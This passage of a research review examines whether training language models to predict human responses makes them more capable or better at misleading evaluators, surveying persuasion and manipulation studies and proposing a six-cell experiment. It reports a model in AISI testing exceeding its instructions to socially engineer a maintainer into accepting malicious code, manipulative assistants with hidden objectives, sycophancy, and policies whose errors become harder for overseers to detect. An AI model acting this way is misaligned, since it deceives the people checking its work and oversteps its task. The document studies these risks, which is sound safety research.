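Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

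Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that outside a paid study, it is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes in such a conversation. The number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. Hypothetically, if a chatbot moved 1,000 people by 13 points, the total change would be 13,000 points, while an advertisement that moved 100,000 people by half a point would produce 50,000. The human persuaders were strangers to their listeners and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the study may also understate how persuasive a trusted friend or a well-equipped campaigner could be.

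These are good reasons to doubt that AI will swing public opinion by 13 points. They are less reassuring about someone who talks to the same assistant every day, because nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. They also hold even if AI is persuasive in a single conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

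### A game that requires knowing the listener

Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of their beliefs and desires. Researchers often test it with questions about characters in a story, which a model may answer by recognising familiar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which the persuader has to act on such an understanding.

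The game has three policy proposals, each with effects on three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The listener likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of these things, and chooses the proposal whose known effects best suit those preferences. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them. Learning two of the missing effects would lead the listener to choose the persuader's favourite, while learning the other two would make a rival proposal look even better.

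Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the listener currently prefers C. The persuader might need to reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, while keeping quiet about the advantages of B. Revealing everything fails, and so does revealing nothing. If a persuader picks *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

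The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance of revealing both helpful ones, given that the harmful ones stayed hidden. The result peaks at 7.5%, at six facts.

In the original game, the listener was a bot that believed every fact it heard and ignored all other appeals. The persuader could see the bot's knowledge and preferences on the screen in the "revealed" version, but had to ask the bot about them in the "hidden" version. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but did no better than chance in the hidden ones. Human persuaders won 22% of the revealed games and 29% of the hidden ones.

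In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and then replaced the bot with people. In one experiment these people acted on preferences the researchers assigned them, and in another they acted on their own. The table gives the percentage of games in which the listener chose the persuader's proposal.

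| Listener | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 29 | 22 |
| Bot | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| People with assigned preferences | Human | 34 | 35 |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own preferences | Human | 37 | 54 |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43 | 94 |

In the hidden games against the bot, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts, about twice as many as human persuaders, and asked fewer questions. This scattershot approach failed with the bot but worked on people. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 asked fewer than one question per two games but won half the games. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

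So o3 could persuade people without working out what they knew or wanted. People often volunteered information about themselves, and they could respond to arguments that the bot would have ignored. Their choices weren't necessarily bad for them. In 19% of the games with assigned preferences, the person chose a better option than the bot would have with the same information, and people almost never chose a worse one.

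### When information about the listener helps

The title of the 2026 paper is right about how o3 persuaded people, but the table also shows that o3's success against the bot rose from 6% to 65% when it could see the listener's knowledge and preferences. o3 could therefore use information about a listener, and its main weakness was in obtaining it. Other problems, such as difficulty planning over several steps or an unfamiliar style of conversation, could have contributed, but a predictor that supplied the missing information should have helped.

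The evidence is weaker with human listeners. The rise from 51% to 66% wasn't statistically significant. The 94% comes from just 18 games. The researchers had excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't fit the listener's own survey answers. With looser exclusion rules, the difference between hidden and revealed games was no longer significant.

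OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so its failure to draw out the bot may not reflect what current models can do. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a study of deception games with 16,000 people. The players had an incentive not to share secret information if their partner was an AI, yet the AI systems were better than humans at extracting it. This isn't the same as changing someone's mind, but it does involve finding out about the listener, which o3 failed to do.

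Some models have also tried to persuade people without being asked to. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A maintainer who reviews code is effectively an overseer, and a model that predicts people well could reveal that person's habits.

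### Personalised messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personalising messages added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Better prompts made models up to 27% more persuasive, and additional training up to 51%. The paper reports three experiments with 76,977 people, which covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues, according to AISI, which helped to run them. The small effect of personalisation suggests that knowing the listener does not matter a great deal in ordinary conversation, since personalised arguments should otherwise be far more persuasive than general ones.

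This fits the MindGames results better than it may seem, because the bot in MindGames explained nothing unless asked. A person in an open conversation usually explains their views, so a profile supplied in advance adds little that the model won't soon learn anyway. A model that can send hundreds of words per reply can also make most of the arguments that a profile would have helped it choose between.

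Personal information may affect flattery more than persuasion, since a short profile of the user was enough to increase inappropriate agreement in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The two results use different measures, so their sizes aren't comparable. But a difference is plausible because a model can agree with someone mainly by knowing what they already think, while changing their mind also takes an argument that works.

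### Training a predictor of persuasion

The 2025 persuasion study also includes a fairly direct test of whether predicting people makes a model more persuasive. One of its training methods used a reward model that learned from earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way made the chatbots more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the chatbots' claims less accurate.

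A predictor of human responses can therefore raise persuasiveness when a system uses it to choose what to say. But the reward model could have done this by learning mainly that replies packed with facts tend to change minds, without learning much about individual listeners. That would also help explain why personalisation added so little. Comparing the reward model with a simpler rule, such as sending the draft with the most factual claims, would show how much more it had learned.

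It also learned from the outcome it was meant to produce. Eye movements, reading times and ordinary ratings don't record whether anyone changed their mind, so they are probably a weaker guide to persuasion. Records that include such changes are riskier to share. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their 2026 study partly because others could have used them, together with the measured changes in opinion, to train persuasive models.

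### The same profile with a different objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make hypothetical decisions with the help of GPT-4o. Some chose a product, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as blaming oneself for the criticism. Participants rated the options before and after talking with GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

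The first version of the assistant was told to help the user. The second earned 100 points for steering the user towards a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same scoring plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three received the user's personality traits. The table shows the results for emotional problems, in per cent.

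| | Helpful | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Switched to the good option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Found the assistant helpful | 87.1 | 86.4 | 75.6 |

For purchases, both manipulative versions led people to switch to a harmful option in about 60% of cases, roughly twice the rate for the helpful version. The study appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports preference shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

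The assistants all knew the same things about the participants' personalities, so this knowledge alone didn't cause the harm. Most of the harm came from the objective, and the extra tactics made no reliable difference. But the manipulative versions were also told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, so the effect of the objective can't be fully separated from the effect of those instructions. And because every version received the personality traits, the experiment can't show whether those traits made any of them more effective.

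Most participants trusted the manipulative assistants. But when buying products, 13% of those who talked to the second version and 29% of those who talked to the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The added tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot.

Telling people about a chatbot's conflict of interest may not protect them from its influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers told people that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers paid to persuade had significantly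 less effect.

### Experts and an agent's preferences

An AI adviser can also greatly influence people without using deceptive arguments. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The specialists worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026), to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it.

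The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option to the specialists, who didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Favouring an option therefore raised the probability that a specialist chose it from 14% to 86%, or by 72 percentage points.

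The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations at random. This had a smaller effect of 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). But the earlier choices shaped the estimate that the recommendation was based on. Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations just from which options the agent had favoured in those four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

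More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The coin flips did not depend on who the specialist was, so the agent can't have gained this influence by picking the options each person would most easily accept. It may have adapted its arguments during the conversation, but a simpler explanation is that both options were reasonable and the agent was good at the work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

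Deferring to such an agent makes sense for someone who wants a sound analysis quickly, but it is a problem when an overseer is supposed to give an independent opinion. If ten reviewers defer to the same agent and it is biased the same way each time, their agreement is little better evidence than a single opinion.

### What training on human responses should add

Training a model to predict people probably won't make it much more persuasive in ordinary political conversation. Current models already beat experts there by supplying many claims quickly, and personal information about the listener has added little. An auxiliary loss for predicting people also doesn't reward a model for changing anyone's mind. But none of the experiments behind these findings trained a model to predict ordinary human-response data, such as eye movements or ratings, and then measured whether it had become more persuasive.

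The risk is greater when a system uses predictions of how people will respond to choose its replies, and benefits from changing what people believe or approve of. The reward model for persuasion shows that choosing replies this way can persuade people even when the model of people is fairly general.

More detailed knowledge of the listener should help an AI most where making more claims doesn't, such as with listeners who say little about themselves or can be put off by a single wrong fact. A careful reviewer is often more like the bot in MindGames than like a talkative member of the public. If a reviewer runs five tests on a faulty program, an AI could get the program past them by knowing which five they will run, but not by making thirty extra claims about it.

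## An experiment that separates understanding from manipulation

Nobody has yet trained a model to predict people's responses and then tested, on human evaluators, whether it does better work or makes more convincing mistakes. Developers already measure how often people approve of a model's outputs and how accurately a reward model predicts their preferences, but neither measurement can distinguish the two, no matter how much data they collect.

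### Why more ratings don't help

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who keeps choosing among the same few options and learns from how each choice turns out, like someone picking a café for lunch. Each meal is good or bad, but a biased user misjudges some of them. If a café's meals are good with probability μ, the user experiences a good meal with probability

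ν = *u* × μ + *v* × (1 − μ)

where *u* is the share of good meals that the user recognises as good, and *v* is the share of bad meals that the user takes for good ones.

Suppose a café gets half its meals right, and the user recognises 90% of the good ones but also enjoys 30% of the bad ones (invented numbers). Then ν is 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased person in a town where the café gets 60% of its meals right and the same formula adjusts every other café's success rate. Biechy and colleagues prove that if both users start with the same expectations and choose by the same rule, someone who sees only their choices can never tell them apart. In their simulations, even the best possible classifier identified the user correctly only half the time.

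The formula has the same form as the one for overall approval at the start of the report, with the share of correct outputs replacing μ, the approval rate for correct outputs replacing *u*, and the false-approval rate replacing *v*. More ratings of the same kind therefore measure overall approval more precisely but don't show where it comes from.

An observer who can intervene sometimes does better. Biechy and colleagues tested this on simulated users by letting the observer make one option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on that option, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. Sixteen forced failures were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. But the method doesn't work for every bias. A user who overlooks some good outcomes and never mistakes a bad one for good reacts to forced failures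 as an unbiased user in the adjusted world would. The researchers also warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real people away.

Researchers can intervene more gently with evaluators by giving them outputs already known to be correct or incorrect, without revealing which are which, and counting the verdicts on correct and incorrect outputs separately.

Reward-model accuracy can't separate understanding from acceptance either, because an accurate reward model will share people's preference for a convincing wrong answer.

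A reward model that always ranks the truly better answer first may still train a policy badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on their spread. A reward model that gives good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.49 ranks them correctly but hardly changes the policy. They prove a lower limit on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold. Their experiments, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, confirmed that a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy in the same training time.

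### Three kinds of training and two rewards

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal. It crosses three kinds of auxiliary training with two later rewards, which gives six cells.

The researchers divide identical copies of one language model into three groups. The first group learns to predict real human responses to texts. The second trains on permuted data, in which the same responses are matched to the wrong texts. The third trains on the same texts for the same length of time, but without response data. The researchers then use reinforcement learning on all the copies, rewarding half of each group for answers that pass a correctness check and the other half for answers that a reward model predicts human evaluators will approve.

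The tasks need answers that the researchers can verify but evaluators can't easily check in the time they have. Programming puzzles with hidden tests would work, as would questions about long documents. The human-response data could be the verdicts, confidence ratings and reading times of people who reviewed answers to other questions. The data must exclude the test questions, because people's verdicts on them would reveal some of the correct answers.

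Before reinforcement learning starts, the copies trained on real data should predict new people's responses better than the copies trained on permuted data. If they don't, the training hasn't taught them anything about people, and the rest of the experiment can't test either hypothesis.

The policy also needs enough information to answer correctly, and the reward model needs enough to judge the answer. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. In the question-answering task, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and in 86–88% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story. Under these conditions, the policy could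 learn little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer language model and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original run. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about 30% of the puzzle descriptions had been cut short. The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the corrected policy might still mislead people when it is wrong. But the original false-approval rates are probably higher than a sound RLHF setup would produce.

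The two rewards should also change the policies at about the same rate. Razin and colleagues argue that a reward with a wider spread of scores can change a policy faster. If the spreads differ, comparing the policies after the same number of steps would confound the kind of reward with the amount of learning. The researchers can put both rewards on a common scale, save copies of each policy throughout training, and compare copies that have moved equally far from the original model.

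### What to measure

Answers are graded by the hidden tests or an answer key, but keys can omit correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of what models learn from an AI judge, used a language model to regrade most of the answers that the key rejected. In a further check, 44 of 52 answers that the key had rejected and the model had accepted were also judged right.

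Such gaps can distort the false-approval rate. Suppose evaluators approve 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If one in ten answers marked wrong is actually right, the measured false-approval rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90%, or 27%. A policy that finds unusual but valid solutions would then look manipulative. To catch this, someone has to audit the answers marked wrong without knowing which policy wrote them.

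Calculating discrimination and criterion also requires evaluators' verdicts on correct answers. Here both measures describe the evaluators, not the policy, so a fall in the criterion means that people have become more willing to approve both good and bad answers.

Persuasion needs a separate test, in which the policy has to argue for an assigned answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a template. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered again. The adviser, usually an AI model, was instructed to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

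The AI had little advantage when it argued for the truth, and only among participants who were already very confident in their first answer. A policy that is equally persuasive when arguing for truth and for falsehood is therefore not unusual. The informative result is how training on human-response data changes its persuasiveness in each case.

Jones and colleagues also found that people need feedback to discover that an AI is unreliable. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the always-right one 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. The main test should withhold feedback, because an overseer rarely learns the truth right after making a judgment.

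Counting false statements can miss manipulation, though it would take less work than measuring persuasion. In one experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for or against conspiracy theories and was constrained to use only accurate information. The constraint weakened its arguments for conspiracies and left those against them about as effective. The model still persuaded some people to believe a conspiracy, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context.

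False statements don't necessarily make a model more persuasive either. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model's persuasiveness didn't change significantly.

The experiment needs to measure both how well a policy argues for an assigned answer and its false-approval rate when it answers as it likes. It needs both because a policy might be very good at defending false claims when told to and still seldom mislead anyone otherwise.

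The last outcome is how well the policies do with evaluators unlike those in training. If the training evaluators were students who ran a few simple tests, the new ones could be professional engineers who read the code. A policy that learned to write better programs should satisfy both groups, but one that learned which tests the students usually run should lose much of its advantage with the engineers.

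### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows how policies trained on real data should differ from those trained on permuted data. If a prediction holds for only one reward, the table lists that reward.

| Outcome | Understanding | Acceptance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Rises | No change | Rises, especially with the correctness reward |
| False-approval rate | No rise | Rises with the approval reward | Level or lower with the correctness reward, higher with the approval reward |
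| Evaluators' discrimination (d′) | Level or higher | Falls with the approval reward | Level or higher with the correctness reward, lower with the approval reward |
| Evaluators' criterion (c) | Little change | Often falls with the approval reward | Often falls with the approval reward |
| Persuasion towards true claims | Rises | Rises with the approval reward | Rises |
| Persuasion towards false claims | No rise | Rises with the approval reward | Rises with the approval reward |
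| Unfamiliar evaluators | Better work still earns approval | Extra false approval shrinks | Better work still earns approval, extra false approval shrinks |

Persuasion towards true claims rises in every column, so it can't distinguish understanding from manipulation on its own. Persuasion towards false claims is better evidence. Correctness and the false-approval rate have to be read together, because a policy may make fewer mistakes while each remaining mistake becomes harder to spot.

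The last row is less decisive than it looks, because students and engineers may share some weaknesses, such as trusting a confident tone. A policy that exploits shared weaknesses would keep its extra false approval with both groups. So if the extra false approval falls with new evaluators, that is good evidence that the policy learned particular people's habits, but if it doesn't fall, that doesn't show the policy is honest.

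If real and permuted data lead to the same results everywhere, the information about people made no measurable difference. If the copies trained on either kind of data also outperform those trained without response data, the auxiliary training helped only by giving the model an additional prediction to learn, as may have happened with GazeReward.

### A worked example

The following rates are invented. To calculate discrimination and criterion, the table assumes that evaluators approve 90% of correct answers in every cell.

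| Reward | Auxiliary data | False-approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Permuted | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Correctness | Real | 17% | 2.24 | −0.16 |
| Approval | Permuted | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Approval | Real | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 |

With the correctness reward, real data lowers the false-approval rate by 3 points. With the approval reward, it raises the rate by 12. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

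(42 − 30) − (17 − 20) = 15 points

Averaged over the two rewards, human-response data raises false approval by 4.5 points, but this average hides that the effect changes direction from one reward to the other. Researchers who tested only the approval reward would find the 12-point rise and might conclude that the data is harmful however developers use it.

The separate effects still matter, because the interaction would also be 15 points if real data cut false approval by 15 points with the correctness reward and left it unchanged with the approval reward. That would be an excellent result, since the data would have made no one easier to mislead.

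The interpretation of the last row depends on how often evaluators approve correct answers. If that rate had risen from 90% to about 95% along with the false-approval rate, d′ would still be about 1.81, and evaluators would be more lenient but just as able to distinguish good answers from bad. Because the rate stays at 90%, d′ falls to 1.48, which means the policy's errors have become harder to tell from its correct work.

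How many wrong answers must people judge to detect this interaction? For a standard two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the number per cell is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sum of *p*(1 − *p*) / interaction²

where *p* is the false-approval rate in each of the four cells. The sum is 0.160 + 0.141 + 0.210 + 0.244 = 0.755, which gives

*n* = 7.85 × 0.755 / 0.15² ≈ 263

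The four cells together need about 1,050 wrong answers. Judging them would take up to 175 hours at ten minutes each, the limit Wen and colleagues set for judging a program. Their whole human study took about 150 hours. Evaluators must also see correct answers, or they will learn to reject everything, and judging those would take more time.

A sample of 263 per cell would also detect the harm in the example, the 12-point rise, about as reliably as the interaction. It would probably miss the benefit, the 3-point fall, which would take roughly 2,600 wrong answers per cell to detect.

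Some evaluators are more lenient than others, so verdicts from the same evaluator are correlated, whereas the formula treats all verdicts as independent. If each evaluator judged 20 wrong answers from a single cell, and differences between evaluators accounted for 5% of the variation in verdicts, the required number of verdicts would rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 513 per cell. Giving every evaluator a mixture of answers from all the cells avoids most of this increase, because a lenient evaluator then raises the approval rate in every cell.

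Variation between training runs is harder to deal with. Two runs with identical settings can produce different policies, and collecting more verdicts on the same policies doesn't remove that difference. Detecting a 15-point interaction with 80% power requires a standard error of about 5.4 points or less. Suppose the false-approval rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs per cell, this variation alone gives a standard error of 5.8 points, so no number of evaluators would achieve that power. With eight runs per cell, about 470 wrong answers per cell would be enough.

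A real interaction may also be much smaller than 15 points. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study of warmth by Ibrahim and colleagues, reports that warmth training raised the error rate by 3.38 points more when users stated a belief than when they didn't. That estimate used about 440,000 observations. The proposed experiment would need about 5,200 wrong answers per cell to detect an interaction of this size, assuming the same variation in verdicts. That would be difficult because participants spend ten minutes on each answer.

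### When ordinary improvement looks like manipulation

Real human data might simply make a model more capable. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions, where evaluators are easier to fool.

Suppose evaluators approve 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 40% of wrong answers to hard ones. A policy that makes 50 mistakes of each kind has a false-approval rate of 25%. If training then eliminates 40 of the easy mistakes and changes nothing else, 60 mistakes remain, and evaluators approve 21 of them. The rate has risen to 35%, although the policy has improved and no mistake has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions that every policy got wrong. With six cells, few such questions may be left, so the analysis should at least compare wrong answers to the same question.

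Better writing is a related problem, because a more fluent model may explain both its right and its wrong answers more clearly, and people may approve more of both. The researchers can measure general ability on unrelated tasks and compare policies that score about the same. They could also add a seventh group that learns to predict equally regular features of the text that don't depend on human responses, such as word length and frequency. If that group's errors became just as convincing, knowledge of people wouldn't be the explanation.

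AI judges would make the experiment far cheaper, and they are useful for choosing tasks and settling the training procedure. But they can't replace people in the main test, because a policy may learn to exploit an AI judge in ways that wouldn't work on people, or people may have weaknesses that the judge lacks. Suh and colleagues found that a large gain with a simulated user may bring no improvement that real people notice.

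Model size also matters. Training dozens of copies is affordable only with small models, which may be unable to use what they learn about people. Large models have already learned a great deal about people from ordinary text, so the extra human-response data may add little. If real and permuted data then gave the same results in a large model, it would mean that the human-response data was safe to add to that model, but the model's existing knowledge of people could still be harmful.

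### Varying and removing what the model knows about people

As a further check on what causes any change, the researchers would keep the number of records constant and match 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of them to the correct texts, permuting the rest. Every policy would then get the same amount of training, and only the amount of real information about people would vary, much as Zhang and colleagues varied only the share of validation seekers.

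If that information makes errors more convincing, the false-approval rate should climb with the share of real records when the reward is approval, but not when the reward is correctness. False approval should also track the model's measured skill at predicting people. If skill levels off at a 50% share of real records while false approval continues to rise, something else is probably responsible. The results might also show an amount of real data that brings most of the improvement in correctness with little of the harm, if one exists.

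In the removal test, the researchers instead remove the information about people from the policy after all training is over and see which abilities decline. If correctness drops, the policy was using the information to do its task. If false approval drops and correctness doesn't, the policy was using it mainly to make errors convincing. If both drop, the same knowledge served both purposes, and developers can't remove the harm this way without losing some of the benefit.

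Researchers could remove the information with gradient reversal, which Merlin and Toneva used with brain scans. They could apply it to evaluators' verdicts, then train a new predictor on the altered representations to check that the information is gone. They would need the permuted control here too.

Another method is to set selected parameters to zero. In their study of in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 parameters in each of two open models, about one in ten million of those eligible. They chose parameters that contributed to agreement with users' false claims but mattered little for answering neutral questions and following instructions. Agreement with false claims fell, even for questions and phrasings that weren't used to select the parameters. Performance in reading, factual recall and programming stayed close to the original. Zeroing random parameters of similar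 size also left general performance largely unchanged, so removing 1,000 parameters isn't harmful in itself.

But the altered models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from such sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The two abilities therefore depend only partly on the same parameters. The procedure didn't consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's work.

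*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention heads, the components that move information between words, greatly reduced agreement with users' wrong opinions and left factual accuracy largely intact. This looks like a cleaner result, but factual accuracy also survived in Shapira and colleagues' models, where the damage appeared only in a test of whether the models would accept a correction. A removal test therefore has to cover the useful abilities most likely to depend on knowledge of people, such as interpreting a vague request or noticing that a reader is confused.

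Researchers can run a quicker test by changing what the policy sees about its evaluator. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model would have answered differently without the user's stated belief, so it compares the model's answers to the same question with and without that belief. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reversed a preference in users' profiles, for example from favouring A to favouring B, and the model's response switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases.

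The proposed experiment could give the policy a description of one evaluator and have a different evaluator judge its answer. If evaluators approved fewer wrong answers when the policy had someone else's description instead of their own, the policy must have been tailoring its errors to the person described. This test would not detect errors that exploit weaknesses everyone shares.

### What existing studies have covered

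Wen and colleagues' work covers the two cells without auxiliary training, one for each reward. Their results for the approval reward have the problems that Chandna and colleagues found. For the correctness reward, Wen and colleagues ran a human study on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the policy had no incentive to explain its answers well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

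The four cells with real or permuted human data are empty. Merlin and Toneva trained models on both kinds of data but did not then train them with a reward.

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) is the closest existing test of the interaction. It trained persuaders with 3 billion parameters to change the views of another language model. The persuader lists three likely objections to its claim, and a small separate predictor estimates how much the listener currently agrees with each. The table gives the average shift in the listener's agreement, in percentage points, for a persuader built on Qwen2.5.

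| | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training to persuade | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| After training to persuade | 14.5 | 19.2 |

Information about the listener did not help the untrained model, but it added nearly 5 points after training with a reward for persuasion. Testing a persuader without the predictions it was trained with might have been an unfair comparison, but a separate persuader that never had them scored a similar 14.7. The predictions were nearly as useful as the listener's actual views, which gave a score of 19.4.

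The larger models that Han and colleagues tested without training them to persuade gained at most about 1.5 points from the predictions. This is to be expected if models use their knowledge of people to persuade mainly when a reward encourages it.

The advantage didn't always carry over to unfamiliar listeners. With Phi-4, the persuader that used predictions scored 22.0 and the one trained without them scored 16.2. With Llama 3.1, the persuader that used predictions scored lower, at 11.3 compared with 12.9. Every listener was a language model, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to people. The topics were controversial opinions, so we can't tell whether the persuader became better at arguing for true claims, false ones or both. Han and colleagues also didn't test predictions that belonged to a different listener, so some of the gain may have come from learning to plan around any set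 of numbers.

| Study | Information about people | Later reward | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Not varied | Approval or correctness | People |
| Merlin and Toneva | Real or permuted brain scans | None | Automated language tests |
| Han and colleagues | Predictions of the listener's views, or none | Persuasion, or none | Language models |

Adding the auxiliary training to the corrected question-answering task, for which Chandna and colleagues have released their code, would probably take the fewest resources of any way to fill the empty cells. Each of their runs took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Eight runs in each of the four cells would take 96 days on one eight-processor machine, or about 12 days on eight such machines, plus the time for the auxiliary training and for people to judge the answers.

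## Deciding what to train on, withhold or keep separate

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers must choose training data without knowing whether a better model of people would make their systems more useful or more misleading. The most cautious choice is to build AI that doesn't model people at all.

### The case for AI without human models

The first reason Kumar and Garrabrant give in *Thoughts on Human Models* is that a system that models people weakens the checks people make on it. As an invented example, suppose half of a system's transport plans are good, and officials approve all of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad plans, an approved plan has a 91% chance of being good. If the system has learned what convinces officials, so that they approve 60% of the bad plans, the chance falls to 63%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who studies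 past exams instead of the subject.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Developers who reject every plan in which they find a flaw, and then adjust the system, gradually select for flaws they can't find. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection weaker than that from optimising for predicted approval, because it acts only once per round of checking rather than throughout training.

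Bugs are also more dangerous in a system that models people. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a system built to satisfy people's preferences would pursue what they most dislike, while a system built to solve puzzles would only perform badly. A faulty system with a good model of human psychology could also predict which mistakes its overseers tend to make. Even if a system represents people's values correctly, outsiders could influence it by threatening the things people care about.

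The other two reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such a model "mind crime". Training a system to predict people who pursue goals might also produce parts of the system that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this risk only slightly.

### What such systems would give up

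Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without human models is hard to put to good use. A theorem prover can't identify which theorems would improve people's lives. Developers can hardly specify a transport system without describing its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made two main objections in a 2021 exchange with Garrabrant. One was that systems without human models could do less, because learning to reason from people is much easier than discovering how to reason from scratch.

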